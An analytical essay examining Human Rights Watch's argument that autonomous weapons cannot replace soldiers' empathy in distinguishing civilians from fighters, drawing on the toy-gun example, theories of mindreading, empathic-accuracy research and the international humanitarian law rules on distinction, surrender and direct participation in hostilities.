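# Human empathy as a safeguard in lethal decisions, and whether technology can replace it

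## The mother, the children and the toy guns: what the argument says

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lawyers, engineers, soldiers and campaigners disagree about whether such weapons could ever comply with the law of war, and part of their disagreement concerns empathy. Opponents hold that soldiers can recognise a harmless person by imagining themselves in that person's place, and that machines cannot. They add that empathy sometimes leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully kill. Defenders answer that fear and anger distort human judgement in combat, and that good sensors and strict programming might protect civilians better.

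The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch made an early case for empathy in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report published in November 2012 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In one example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argued that a human soldier could identify with the mother's fear and the children's game, would see that they meant no harm, and would hold fire. An autonomous weapon might register only someone running towards it and "two armed individuals", and it might attack. Human Rights Watch wrote that "technological fixes" could not give a weapon the ability to relate to people that is needed to understand such cues.

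Human Rights Watch adapted the scene from a chapter by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello in the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012), and credits them in a footnote. The chapter is about the difficulties of moving armed robots from places without civilians to places where civilians live. Human Rights Watch also drew on it for two of the main steps in the argument.

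### The weapon and the law

In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved in firing them. Some fire only on a human command, some fire on their own while an operator watches and can override them, and some need no human input at all. The organisation called this last group "fully autonomous", along with weapons whose operators supervise them so little that the override is meaningless. It wrote that no such weapon existed yet, but it described several precursors. South Korea had installed SGR-1 sentry robots for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. They could detect people two miles away by day, but a soldier still had to give the order to fire.

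The empathy argument applies to weapons that target people. It has little bearing on the Phalanx gun, which American warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, because a missile has no state of mind to read.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians as such. When armies wear uniforms, soldiers can often tell combatants from civilians by their clothing. But Human Rights Watch pointed out that the states most likely to field autonomous weapons first, including the United States and Israel, had mostly been fighting insurgents who wore no uniform and mixed with the population. In such wars, soldiers have to judge by what people do. The law forbids them to target civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a rule that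 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out to explain in its 2009 guidance.

A civilian directly participates in hostilities by committing specific hostile acts, and loses protection while committing them. States have never agreed on exactly which acts count. A villager who fires on a patrol clearly takes part, but a child waving a plastic rifle and a mother chasing that child do not, so nobody in the toy-gun case is a lawful target. Firing on any of them would be a false alarm, meaning that the soldier or weapon had wrongly identified a harmless person as a threat.

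### The argument in five steps

Human Rights Watch made its argument in a few sentences of running prose. Laid out in order, with the conclusion last, it goes like this:

1. Telling civilians from fighters often requires knowing what a person intends.
2. A soldier learns what people intend by reading their emotions.
3. Only a being that has emotions can read the emotions of others.
4. No technical fix, whether a sensor, a program or a firing rule, can supply emotions.
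5. An autonomous weapon will therefore fire in cases where a soldier would not.

The opening premise has the broadest support. Guarini and Bello wrote that where one cannot assume that everyone present is a combatant, somebody has to work out who is, and this "frequently requires the attribution of intention". Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, reached a similar view by considering programming in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), another chapter of *Robot Ethics*. He observed that a programmer could easily write an instruction not to shoot civilians. The instruction would work only if the computer also had a precise definition of a civilian, and the law does not provide one. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, in essence, as anyone who is not a combatant.

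Sharkey doubted that a robot could gather the facts needed to apply even a perfect definition. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors might establish that something is a human being, or at least an animal, but not much else. Sharkey concluded that choosing whom to kill when fighting insurgents would have to rest on "theory of mind", the ability to understand what other people intend and to predict what they will probably do. Sharkey believed that machines lack this human ability, and Human Rights Watch quoted the passage to support its own claim.

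Sharkey's reasons differ from those of Human Rights Watch, though, because that passage does not make emotion a condition of understanding people. Sharkey complained that laboratory systems could recognise a facial expression but did not work well on people in motion, and that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Better engineering could in principle remove these weaknesses. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, similarly approached mindreading as one of the abilities a robot must have to behave ethically. The robot would need to infer correctly the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with, and to solve the frame problem, which is the difficulty of working out which facts in a situation matter to a decision. One can therefore accept that a weapon must be able to infer people's intentions and still regard that ability as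 something to build.

Human Rights Watch needed the premises about emotion to reach the stronger claim, that no weapon could ever do this, but its wording is weaker than that conclusion requires. It called understanding someone's emotional state "one way to determine intention". If there are other ways, a weapon without emotions might use them. The toy-gun case contains several other clues to intention, since the children are small, the guns are toys, and the mother is shouting at the children, not at the soldier. A soldier who speaks her language could learn nearly everything that matters from her words, without sharing her fear.

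The premise that only a feeling being can read feelings comes from Guarini and Bello, who stated it with a condition. They wrote that a system without emotion could not predict other people's emotions or actions "based on its own states", because it has no emotional states. This is hard to dispute, since a machine that has never been afraid cannot use its own fear to predict what a frightened mother will do next. But the quoted sentence rules out only using oneself as a model of the other person, and a machine might instead learn how frightened people look, sound and move by observing many of them. The argument also needs the claim that learning from observation must always fall short, which the quoted sentence does not show.

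Human Rights Watch considered two technical fixes. The first was an "ethical governor" designed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. This program would check each planned attack against the law and the military's own rules, block any attack that broke them, and estimate the likely civilian harm from the rest. One of its checks is whether the target is a combatant, which is exactly what is in doubt when the mother starts running. The second was "strong AI", a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought. Human Rights Watch replied that even a machine with human-like cognition would lack emotion, compassion and the ability to understand humans. This reply assumes that understanding people is separate from intelligence, and Human Rights Watch gave no separate evidence for that, so anyone who doubts that feelings are needed to recognize feelings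 in others has little reason to accept it.

The conclusion also claims slightly more than the example supports. Human Rights Watch wrote that the soldier "would" hold fire and that the weapon "might" attack. A weapon that fails to interpret the scene will shoot only if its firing rule allows it to shoot at armed figures in that case, and a designer could choose a different rule. The argument also assumes the soldier's restraint, which depends on reading three people correctly within seconds and perhaps in fear. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons generally have an idealised soldier in mind.

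The example also mixes two problems that Human Rights Watch distinguished, poor sensors and the lack of human qualities, the second of which it considered more serious. The weapon in the toy-gun case fails partly because it registers two armed individuals where there are two children with toys, and a better camera might correct that. Sharkey's chapter offers a cleaner test, in which someone has forced children to carry empty rifles. Those rifles are real, so recognising them does not help. An observer has to notice that the children are acting under compulsion and mean no harm.

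### Two jobs for empathy

Sharkey paired the children with another example, insurgents who are burying their dead. These mourners are correctly identified as enemy fighters, and the law may well permit an attack on them. Sharkey listed the burial among situations in which lethal force is "inappropriate", a broader term than "unlawful". A soldier who holds fire at the burial has some reason other than believing the mourners are harmless.

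Human Rights Watch gave its own example of this in a later chapter of *Losing Humanity*. A child points a gun at a robot in a combat zone, and the robot shoots. The organisation accepted that shooting might be lawful, though not necessarily the most ethical response. A human soldier might remember their own children, hold fire, and look for a more merciful solution, such as capturing the child or advancing in a different direction.

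A soldier who encounters the mother and her children with toy guns has to recognize that they are no threat. When a child points a real gun, the soldier may have every fact right, including the danger, and still spare the child. Empathy is supposed to make both responses possible, but the word covers more than one ability.

Researchers commonly divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something of what that person feels. A definition by Belzung, cited by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, includes both: empathy is a response triggered by another person's emotional state and also a more or less precise understanding of that person's mental states. Schmetkamp (2020) separates empathy, in which a person stays aware of the difference between self and other, from emotional contagion, in which one person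 simply catches another's mood. The distinction matters for an armed soldier because one who merely caught the mother's fear would be more frightened and possibly more dangerous.

Recognising that the family is harmless requires at least cognitive empathy. The claim that only a feeling being can read feelings depends on whether this recognition also requires affective empathy. Sparing the armed child requires compassion, a concern for another person that moves one to spare or help them. Human Rights Watch linked empathy and compassion through identification, quoting Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, which describes emotional identification with civilians as "an important part of the empathy that is central to compassion".

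In practice, a person can have one of these abilities without the other. An interrogator may read a prisoner's fear very accurately and use it against the prisoner. A soldier full of pity for civilians may still misjudge a stranger running towards a checkpoint. Evidence about one ability is also of little use in judging the other. A trial in which software raised fewer false alarms than soldiers do would weaken the claim that recognition needs feeling, but it would not show whether the software could replace mercy.

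The layout of *Losing Humanity* reflects this division. Human Rights Watch treated recognition as a matter of legal compliance, and called understanding the intentions behind a person's actions "something a robot could not do". It discussed compassion as a non-legal check on killing, alongside political leaders' reluctance to risk their own troops. A reader can accept the legal argument without accepting the one about compassion, since people disagree over whether soldiers ought to spare lawful targets.

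### How Human Rights Watch restated the claim in 2025

Thirteen years later, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic returned to the subject in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). The report examines autonomous weapons mainly under human rights law, which applies in peace as well as in war, and it repeats the claim about reading people, this time for police officers rather than soldiers. Human Rights Watch argued that officers can generally relate to an individual as a fellow human being, and that this can help them read the person's intentions. It added that autonomous weapons would face similar challenges under the rules for armed conflict.

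Human Rights Watch acknowledged that companies and governments now market video systems that they claim can detect weapons in a camera feed. It replied that such systems may not correctly interpret context, such as tone of voice or facial expression. A system that identified the guns as toys would resolve part of the problem in the 2012 example, though Human Rights Watch did not return to that example in this passage.

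It also raised the new difficulty that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who does not know how to act before an armed robot may show fear or anxiety, and the robot may classify those signs as a threat. The mother in the toy-gun case would be running towards a weapon that might itself be causing her panic. This objection would apply to any system that had learned from how people behave around other people, whether or not machines can have feelings. Trials could measure how often the mistake occurs.

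Human Rights Watch now varies in how firmly it says that machines could never do what the soldier does. In the summary, it said technical limitations "suggest" that automated systems would never match distinctly human abilities at certain tasks, and stated flatly that the weapons could not identify subtle cues of human behaviour. It was more cautious in the detailed discussion, where it said an autonomous weapon might miss important clues "at least at this point" and that it "seems unlikely" one could ever interpret people as accurately as a human does. This is a forecast, whereas in 2012 the organisation declared it impossible. The standard has also changed to a comparison with human accuracy, which researchers can test.

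Human Rights Watch repeated the premise about emotion in a blunter form, writing that a system "could not predict the emotions or action of others" because it has no emotions itself. It had quoted the same words from Guarini and Bello in 2012, but this time it left out the condition "based on its own states". Without that condition, the sentence means that a machine could not predict anyone's feelings or actions by any method. This is a much stronger claim, and a single reliable prediction by a machine would refute it.

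Bonnie Docherty, the report's lead author, acknowledged in Human Rights Watch's accompanying press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), that human beings "often egregiously violate human rights". Docherty maintained that replacing human soldiers and police with machines would be worse, because people are able to uphold rights, while machines can neither comply with them nor understand the consequences of what they do. This argument is about what people and machines are capable of, so figures on how often soldiers shoot the wrong person do not refute it. However, it does not show that civilians would be safer with soldiers than with machines.

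In case its forecast proved wrong, Human Rights Watch also wrote that other objections would remain even if technology overcame the obstacles to assessing a target. One is the objection from dignity, that a machine that is not alive cannot understand or respect the value of the life it takes. On this view, even a weapon that assessed the mother and her children perfectly and held its fire should not be making the decision.

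## How identifying with someone could reveal what they intend

In the toy-gun case, the soldier is supposed to understand the mother by identifying with her, which means imagining himself in her place. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people understand each other this way. They use the term "mindreading" for working out what another person believes, feels or intends. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because only some kinds of mindreading would require a machine to have feelings.

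### Two theories of mindreading

Simulation theory holds that people use their own minds as models of other minds. The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman are among its main proponents. According to Mitchell (2005), they reason that nobody has direct access to another person's mind, but everyone has continuous first-hand experience of a very similar one, their own. To predict how a friend will take bad news, a person imagines receiving it and notes their own reaction. Similarly, engineers can learn how a real wing will behave by testing a model in a wind tunnel, even if they cannot solve the equations for the airflow.

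The rival view, called theory-theory, holds that people understand each other by applying general beliefs about how minds work, such as that thirsty people look for water. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, compares this everyday psychology to everyday physics. People could build these beliefs from observation, inference and instruction, perhaps starting from some inborn concepts, and then use them to explain or predict what someone does. Strong versions of simulation theory deny that people need any such beliefs.

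Saxe argues against simulation by pointing out that both children and adults make systematic mistakes about how other people think. If observers used their own minds as models, their predictions should reproduce the quirks that human minds share. Saxe instead takes the mistakes as signs that observers rely on a faulty theory of how minds work. A defender of simulation can reply that a good model still gives bad results when it is given the wrong information.

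Few people now need to choose one theory for every case. In *Mind Perception*, Ames and Mason review models of how people shift between strategies, sometimes projecting their own states onto others and sometimes relying on other knowledge. For the argument about weapons, whether any method without feeling would be good enough matters more than which method people use most.

### The toy-gun case by each route

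A soldier who simulates might reach the right answer like this:

1. He imagines being a parent whose children are waving toy guns near an armed stranger.
2. He lets his own mind respond to the imagined scene. He feels something like fear for the children, and an urge to run to them and shout.
3. He compares this response with what the woman is doing. She is running and shouting, so he concludes that she is afraid for her children and wants to protect them.
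4. He predicts that she will grab the children or the toys and will not attack him.

This sequence begins with the woman's actual situation, which the soldier does not yet know. He sees only a woman running towards him and has to infer her reasons. One way is to imagine himself in each of several situations she might be in. An attacker might run at him too, so running fits both an attacker and a frightened mother. Shouting at the children to stop fits the mother much better, provided he can tell whom she is shouting at and roughly what the words mean.

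He also has to keep his own state of mind out of the simulation. He is armed, possibly frightened, and thinking about his own safety, while the woman is thinking about her children. If his alarm affects the simulation, he may attribute hostility to her. The simulation also has to include her beliefs about him. She is running because she knows the guns are toys and fears that he does not.

A soldier who reasons from generalisations can reach the same conclusion without imagining himself as anyone else. He knows that small children play at war, that parents protect their children, and that people shout warnings when they think someone is in danger. If he sees a woman running towards two small children near a soldier and shouting at them, he can use this knowledge to infer that she is frightened and predict what she will do next. His own fear plays no part in the inference, although he may have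 learned some of the generalisations by being afraid himself.

This route relies on generalisations that have exceptions, so the soldier has to know when each one applies. If his training has taught him that insurgents in the area send women ahead to distract patrols, he will have to weigh that against what he knows about mothers. Neither method works if he doesn't notice that two of the people in front of him are children.

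### What a system without feelings cannot do

Guarini and Bello claim that a system without emotions cannot predict people's emotions from its own states. This applies only to the first route, which depends on imagined danger producing something like fear. It does not rule out inferring emotions from generalisations, which requires no such reaction.

The claim still allows a machine to simulate reasoning, which is part of what people simulate in each other. A chess player may predict an opponent's move by asking what they would play from the other side of the board, and a chess program can do the same with the search it uses to choose its own moves. Similarly, a route-planning machine could work out where a running person is heading by giving its planner that person's position and a possible destination. It would still need another way to learn that the person was running because they were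 afraid.

The case against autonomous weapons therefore depends on whether simulating another person's feelings works much better than the alternatives. Psychologists have evidence on this from patients who seem to have lost both an emotion and the ability to recognise it in others, and from experiments on whether imagining oneself in another person's place makes judgements more accurate.

### Patients who lose a feeling and its recognition

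In 2005, Goldman and Chandra Sripada brought together evidence from patients who had trouble both recognising fear, disgust or anger in faces and producing the same emotion. Simulation theory explains why the two problems occur together. If people recognise fear by partly reproducing it, then damage to whatever produces fear should also damage recognition. Theory-theory gives no obvious reason why someone who stops feeling an emotion should also have trouble recognising it.

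The evidence on fear centres on the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain. In *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, Adolphs compared patients with amygdala damage to patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Damage on both sides impaired the ability to recognise fearful expressions and to call them to mind, but left verbal knowledge about fear relatively unaffected. This main finding comes from a single person, the only patient with damage on both sides.

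For disgust, the best-known case is a man whom Andrew Calder and colleagues described in 2000. He had damage to the insula, a brain region involved in sensing the state of the body, and to nearby structures. He was poor at recognising disgust in faces and in sounds such as retching, and he reported feeling less disgust than other people.

These cases support a link between feeling an emotion and recognising it in others, but they do not show that recognition depends on feeling, because one injury can damage two abilities that rely on the same tissue. In the simulation account of fear recognition, as Adolphs (2006) describes it, the amygdala connects the sight of a face to a representation of how the other person's body presumably feels, either directly or by first causing an emotional response in the viewer's own body. Adolphs calls this account incomplete. In 2005 he and his colleagues had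 reported that a woman with amygdala damage on both sides hardly looked at the eyes in photographs of faces. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. At least part of her difficulty therefore came from where she looked, which can be corrected without restoring any feeling.

Philosophers still disagree about the role of simulation in understanding other people. Yousefi Heris, whose doctoral thesis reviews the evidence on fear, disgust and anger, argues that emotion recognition does not work by simulation at all. Other philosophers think people use simulation for some steps and general knowledge for others.

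The soldier also, unlike someone tested with photographs, may see the mother from behind or from a hundred metres away, with her face hidden or blurred, and have to judge by her voice and the way she moves. Researchers have studied faces far more than posture or gait, and a deficit in reading faces need not extend to other cues. A patient who cannot pick out a frightened face may still be able to explain that a mother fears for children in danger, and in the toy-gun case that knowledge would be most of what an observer needs to work out her intention.

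### Does taking someone's place make people more accurate?

Even if people do simulate one another, they might do it badly. The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to measure empathic accuracy, his term for how well people infer each other's thoughts and feelings. In a typical study, researchers film two people in conversation. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes that down. Another viewer watches the recording, pauses at the same moments, and guesses what the person was thinking or feeling. Judges score how closely the guesses match the written reports.

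*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites Ickes's work among many studies in which people did better than chance at this sort of task but were far from perfect. Ickes's viewers also had advantages that a soldier often lacks. They could usually hear the conversation and understand the language, and they were in no danger.

Ickes's method measures how accurate people are, but not whether imagining themselves in the other person's place makes them more accurate. Eyal and colleagues tested that directly. They first described some of their planned tests to 336 people online and asked whether participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than those given no special instruction. About 68% expected the imagining to help, and the researchers had initially thought it could too.

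They then ran 25 experiments. In some, participants had to name the emotion in photographs of faces or bodies, tell real smiles from fake ones, or judge whether someone on video was lying. In others, they predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers they had just met, or of their own partners. Those told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so, and they took longer over the standard tests. But across all 25 experiments they were slightly less accurate than the control groups, by 0.23 standard deviations.

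The tests with photographs come closest to the soldier's task. People shown 24 posed faces, each expressing happiness, sadness, anger or fear, typically got 18 to 20 right without special instructions and 17 to 19 right when they took the person's perspective. With body postures, the averages were 16.5 and 15.9 out of 24. Participants who judged whether people on video were telling the truth got about 5 out of 10 right in both groups, the score expected from guessing.

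Some of the other instructions were even closer to what Human Rights Watch had in mind. In one experiment, Eyal and colleagues told a group to consult their own feelings when judging faces, and this group did significantly worse than the control group. Telling people to empathise with the person in the photograph, or to copy the person's expression, did not significantly improve their performance. Eyal and colleagues tried each of these instructions in only one or two experiments, so the individual results are weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

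In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements of opinion. Some used whatever strategy they liked, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and some spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right |
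|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking worked much better than imagining, but only for the statements the couples had discussed. Predictors in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done, and those who had asked were barely more confident than the rest. A soldier's certainty that he understands the mother would therefore be poor evidence that he does.

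Eyal and colleagues point out that their control groups were also trying to work out what other people thought, because the test required it, and that some of them may have simulated without being told to. The experiments therefore show that deliberately imagining oneself in someone's place adds little to what people do anyway, not that people never simulate or that simulation is useless. A soldier may also fail earlier, by never considering what the scene looks like to the mother. Prompting him to consider it might lead him to use what he already knows about parents and children. Eyal and colleagues allow for this possibility, and note that people need time and attention to consider another point of view and otherwise fall back on their own. The next sections discuss soldiers who have little time or attention to spare.

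The review *Through a looking glass, darkly* similarly concludes from the wider research that perspective taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances. One may be when the observer can see what the other person is reacting to. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed how someone had felt about a series of emotionally charged pictures. Those who saw the pictures guessed far more accurately than those who watched a video of the person's face. People also greatly overestimated how much they could learn from the face.

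This result gives the identification argument some support. People who see the same picture can consult their own reaction to it, much as simulation theory describes. They could also reason that most people find such pictures upsetting, so the experiment does not favour either theory. It suggests that the soldier would do better to look at what the mother is looking at, her children and his rifle, than to search her face for signs of fear.

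### How differently people picture fear

Faces are harder to rely on because people do not agree on what a given emotion looks like. In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition* (Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues, 2022), 336 people created the faces they thought expressed happiness, sadness, anger and fear. In each round, a participant saw ten computer-generated faces and picked those that best matched the emotion. A program then combined and altered the chosen faces to make ten new ones. By the eleventh round, participants were generally satisfied with the face they had created.

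The finished faces varied from person to person far more than random noise in the procedure could explain. Binetti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the faces into four clusters, one for each emotion. It placed 97% of the happy faces in the right cluster and 82% of the angry ones, but only 63% of the fearful faces and 58% of the sad ones. It put 24% of the faces that people made to show fear in the angry cluster, because they were more like the typical angry face in this collection than the typical fearful one.

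These percentages describe how much the faces overlapped, not how often people mistake fear for anger, and nobody in the study was looking at a person who was really afraid. Binetti and colleagues checked whether the differences affected recognition by asking 35 of the participants to label faces that others had made. Accuracy fell significantly only when a face was very unlike the one the participant had made for the same emotion. A follow-up, *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions*, found that people also differ substantially in how wide a range of faces they accept as showing a particular emotion.

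Mistaking fear for anger is the dangerous error for the mother, because it gives a soldier a reason to think she means him harm. His idea of a frightened face may be quite different from hers, and recreating her expression in his mind will not help if he attaches the wrong emotion to it.

### A foreign soldier and a local family

Human Rights Watch was writing mainly about wars in which foreign or occupying troops patrol among civilians. A soldier in such a war may share no language, religion or upbringing with the people he is watching. Simulation depends on the two minds being alike, and people seem to adjust their methods accordingly. In three studies reported in 2004 in *Inside the Mind Reader's Toolkit*, Daniel Ames manipulated how similar participants felt to the person they were judging. Participants who felt less similar projected less of their own thoughts and feelings onto that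 person and relied more on stereotypes about the person's group.

A soldier who sees the mother as a foreigner from a hostile village may therefore never simulate her, and instead judge her by what he believes about people from such villages. He might believe that civilians there help insurgents, or that anyone running at a patrol is a suicide bomber. Stereotypes can affect judgements of intention even when the person being judged is a child. *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds*, a post on the cognitive-science blog iCog, describes a study in which the race of a child in a picture influenced whether young participants thought the child meant harm.

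Writing as a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, Cutright (2021) argues in *Empathy and Jus in bello* that nationalism, racism and the conviction of fighting for a just cause encourage soldiers to see enemies as less than human. Soldiers can come to see civilians they associate with the enemy the same way. If Ames is right, soldiers who think this way will be less inclined to judge what a local family is thinking by what they would think themselves, so identification is least likely in the situations where Human Rights Watch's argument depends on it.

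The soldier might still feel similar to the woman in another way. If he has children, he may see her first as a parent, and then his own experience becomes relevant. Ames's finding concerns a general sense of similarity, which may depend on what the soldier notices. Human Rights Watch makes a similar assumption in its other example, where a soldier facing an armed child remembers his own children.

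Projection can give the wrong answer even when someone feels similar to the other person. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them. Assuming agreement works for couples because they tend to have similar views. A soldier and a local mother may both love their children and still have very different ideas about how to behave near an armed patrol. A soldier who has learned to stop and raise his hands may think that no innocent person would run towards a rifle, so projection would make the mother look more suspicious to him if she ran.

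Stereotypes can also give the correct answer, as the generalisation that mothers protect their children does in the toy-gun case. An observer who knew that children in the area often play with toy guns would be even better able to judge the situation. In both cases, accurate knowledge of the people concerned helps, and a soldier can acquire it from briefings or from months of living nearby, without feeling what those people feel.

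Defenders of empathy in the armed forces often have this kind of knowledge in mind. *Empathy's Role in Military Meaning*, an article in the military ethics journal Ethik und Militär, recommends cognitive empathy that takes account of the other person's circumstances and culture, and argues that this protects soldiers from shallow stereotypes. It calls for some sense of how another person's experience feels, as well as factual knowledge. It also warns that soldiers can identify too much with someone and lose their independent judgement, or empathise only with their own side.

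Jeff Hall, a US Army officer in Iraq, dealt with the relatives of a family accidentally killed in an attack while travelling in their car. Ethik und Militär says Hall understood through empathy that the bodies had to be returned quickly. But the relatives had also asked him for a quick burial, so he did not have to imagine himself in their place to know what they wanted. The mother in the toy-gun case also says what she wants, though a foreign soldier may need an interpreter to understand her.

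## What the law asks a soldier to know about intentions

A soldier can learn a good deal about what the mother wants from her shouts and movements. Human Rights Watch assumed that the law often requires him to know this. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, calls that assumption "significantly overstated" in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that whether a soldier may attack someone usually depends on what that person wears or does, regardless of what the person is thinking.

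### Uniforms and raised hands

In a war between states, the enemy may attack uniformed soldiers, and militia members who wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, at any time unless wounds, sickness or surrender have taken them out of the fight. A soldier asleep in a camp far behind the front is a lawful target, and so is a conscript who has privately resolved never to fire a shot. The attacker has to recognise the uniform or sign but does not need to know the wearer's intentions. According to Heller, critics of autonomous weapons generally accept that machines may be able to recognise uniforms and signs.

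Surrender looks harder because the treaty rule mentions intention. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention, since the signs vary between countries and types of unit. Heller replies that the article protects people for what they express. In the examples given by the official commentary on the protocol, soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, aircrews waggle their wings, and ships cease fire and lower their flag. A soldier who wants to give up but keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Once he has raised his hands, the enemy must spare him, even if they suspect a trick, until he does something hostile such as picking up his rifle again.

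Heller's reply works better for hidden wishes than for unclear gestures. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and since updated, points out that states have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded man may wave his arms incoherently because he is in pain. A soldier laying down his rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it.

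Sparrow has a point, because someone has to interpret such a gesture, and its meaning depends on local custom and on what has just happened. But a person who surrenders is trying to make the enemy understand. Interpreting a signal is usually easier than discovering a state of mind that someone has not signalled, and it requires knowledge of conventions more than shared feeling.

Some fighters give the signal falsely. Under the law, it is perfidy to win an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, intending to betray that trust. Sparrow argued that a machine would therefore have to distinguish real intentions from feigned ones. Heller agrees that this is harder than recognising the signal, but doubts that soldiers are any better at it than machines would be. Fighters have posed as civilians for decades, perhaps centuries, even though doing so often exposes them to attack. Heller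 reasons that they would have stopped if soldiers generally saw through it. This inference is a little hasty, since fighters may keep using a trick that works only occasionally. Still, Article 41 doesn't require a soldier to detect the lie before the other person acts on it.

### What counts as taking part in the fighting

Nobody in the toy-gun case wears a uniform, so a soldier could lawfully target the mother or the children only if they were directly participating in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC set three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

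1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The harm would follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

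The first condition depends on "objective likelihood", meaning the harm that one could reasonably expect in the circumstances. Unarmed acts can meet it, including clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's phones. Experts whom the ICRC consulted discussed a civilian woman who kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover, to show attackers where the troops were. They thought her case turned on how much her information contributed to the attack. A civilian who refuses to act as an informant does not meet the condition, whatever the reason.

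The ICRC also considered whether civilians who fight repeatedly should lose their protection between attacks if they intend to keep fighting. It decided they should not, because soldiers could not reliably tell who had such an intention and would make "erroneous or arbitrary attacks against civilians". Human Rights Watch wants soldiers to read intentions so that they will spare people, but the ICRC worried that soldiers would misread intentions and kill people.

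Heller quotes the ICRC's explanation that the word "designed" in the third condition refers to the "objective purpose of the act" and "does not depend on the mindset of every participating individual". Personal distress, preferences and mental ability generally make no difference. A driver who delivers ammunition to the front line takes part in hostilities whether he believes in the cause or only wants the pay.

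However, an act's purpose is not always visible. In its newer paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him from attack if he wants them for personal gain, but he loses that protection if he is stealing them to help the enemy, because he is then directly participating in hostilities. The two thefts could look the same to a sentry. The ICRC now says that these assessments concern "status, conduct, intent and causality", which gives intent a more prominent place than the 2009 explanation did.

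The two statements can be reconciled if the purpose of a theft is a fact about the plan behind it, such as that a truck is waiting to take the rifles to the insurgents. But a sentry who cannot see the truck still has to infer the plan. Similarly, a curious neighbour might look into the building as often as the woman who was spotting for the attackers. Heller is largely right about what the legal test measures, but to apply it, an observer may still need to work out what someone is up to.

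Sharkey's example of children forced to carry empty rifles shows the same gap. Their unwillingness would not normally decide their legal position, since the ICRC sets such factors aside. It matters more that empty rifles cannot shoot anyone. A soldier cannot see whether a rifle is loaded, but signs that the children were forced might make him wonder.

### Doubt and self-defence

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The ICRC describes their task as assessing whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". The soldier therefore needs positive grounds for thinking that he may attack the mother, and he does not have to establish that she is harmless before holding fire. A woman running with empty hands gives him no such grounds, even if he has no idea why she is running.

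A soldier or weapon with no understanding of the mother can therefore obey the law by holding fire. Article 50 concerns whether someone is a civilian, and a small child clearly is. In the toy-gun case, the doubt is about what the child is doing, but the ICRC's warning about speculative grounds for attack suggests similar caution.

The doubt rule helps only if the observer notices a reason for doubt. A child pointing what looks exactly like a Kalashnikov appears to give grounds for an attack. A soldier who understands how children play, and what frightens their mothers, may suspect that the rifle is a toy, and that suspicion brings the rule into play. A weapon that failed to detect those signs would have no evidence to set against the shape of the gun and might register no doubt.

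A soldier who shot one of the children would probably say in his defence that he thought the child was about to kill him, not that the child was directly participating in hostilities. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, commonly allow them to fire in self-defence at someone who shows hostile intent, meaning someone they perceive as an imminent threat. The ICRC explicitly distinguishes hostile intent from the third condition for direct participation.

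The two tests can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a child finds a loaded rifle, takes it for a toy and points it at the soldier. The child is not trying to help either side, so the act probably lacks the required link to the conflict, yet the soldier's life is in danger. By contrast, the driver with the ammunition is taking part in hostilities but may pose no immediate threat to anyone he meets on the road.

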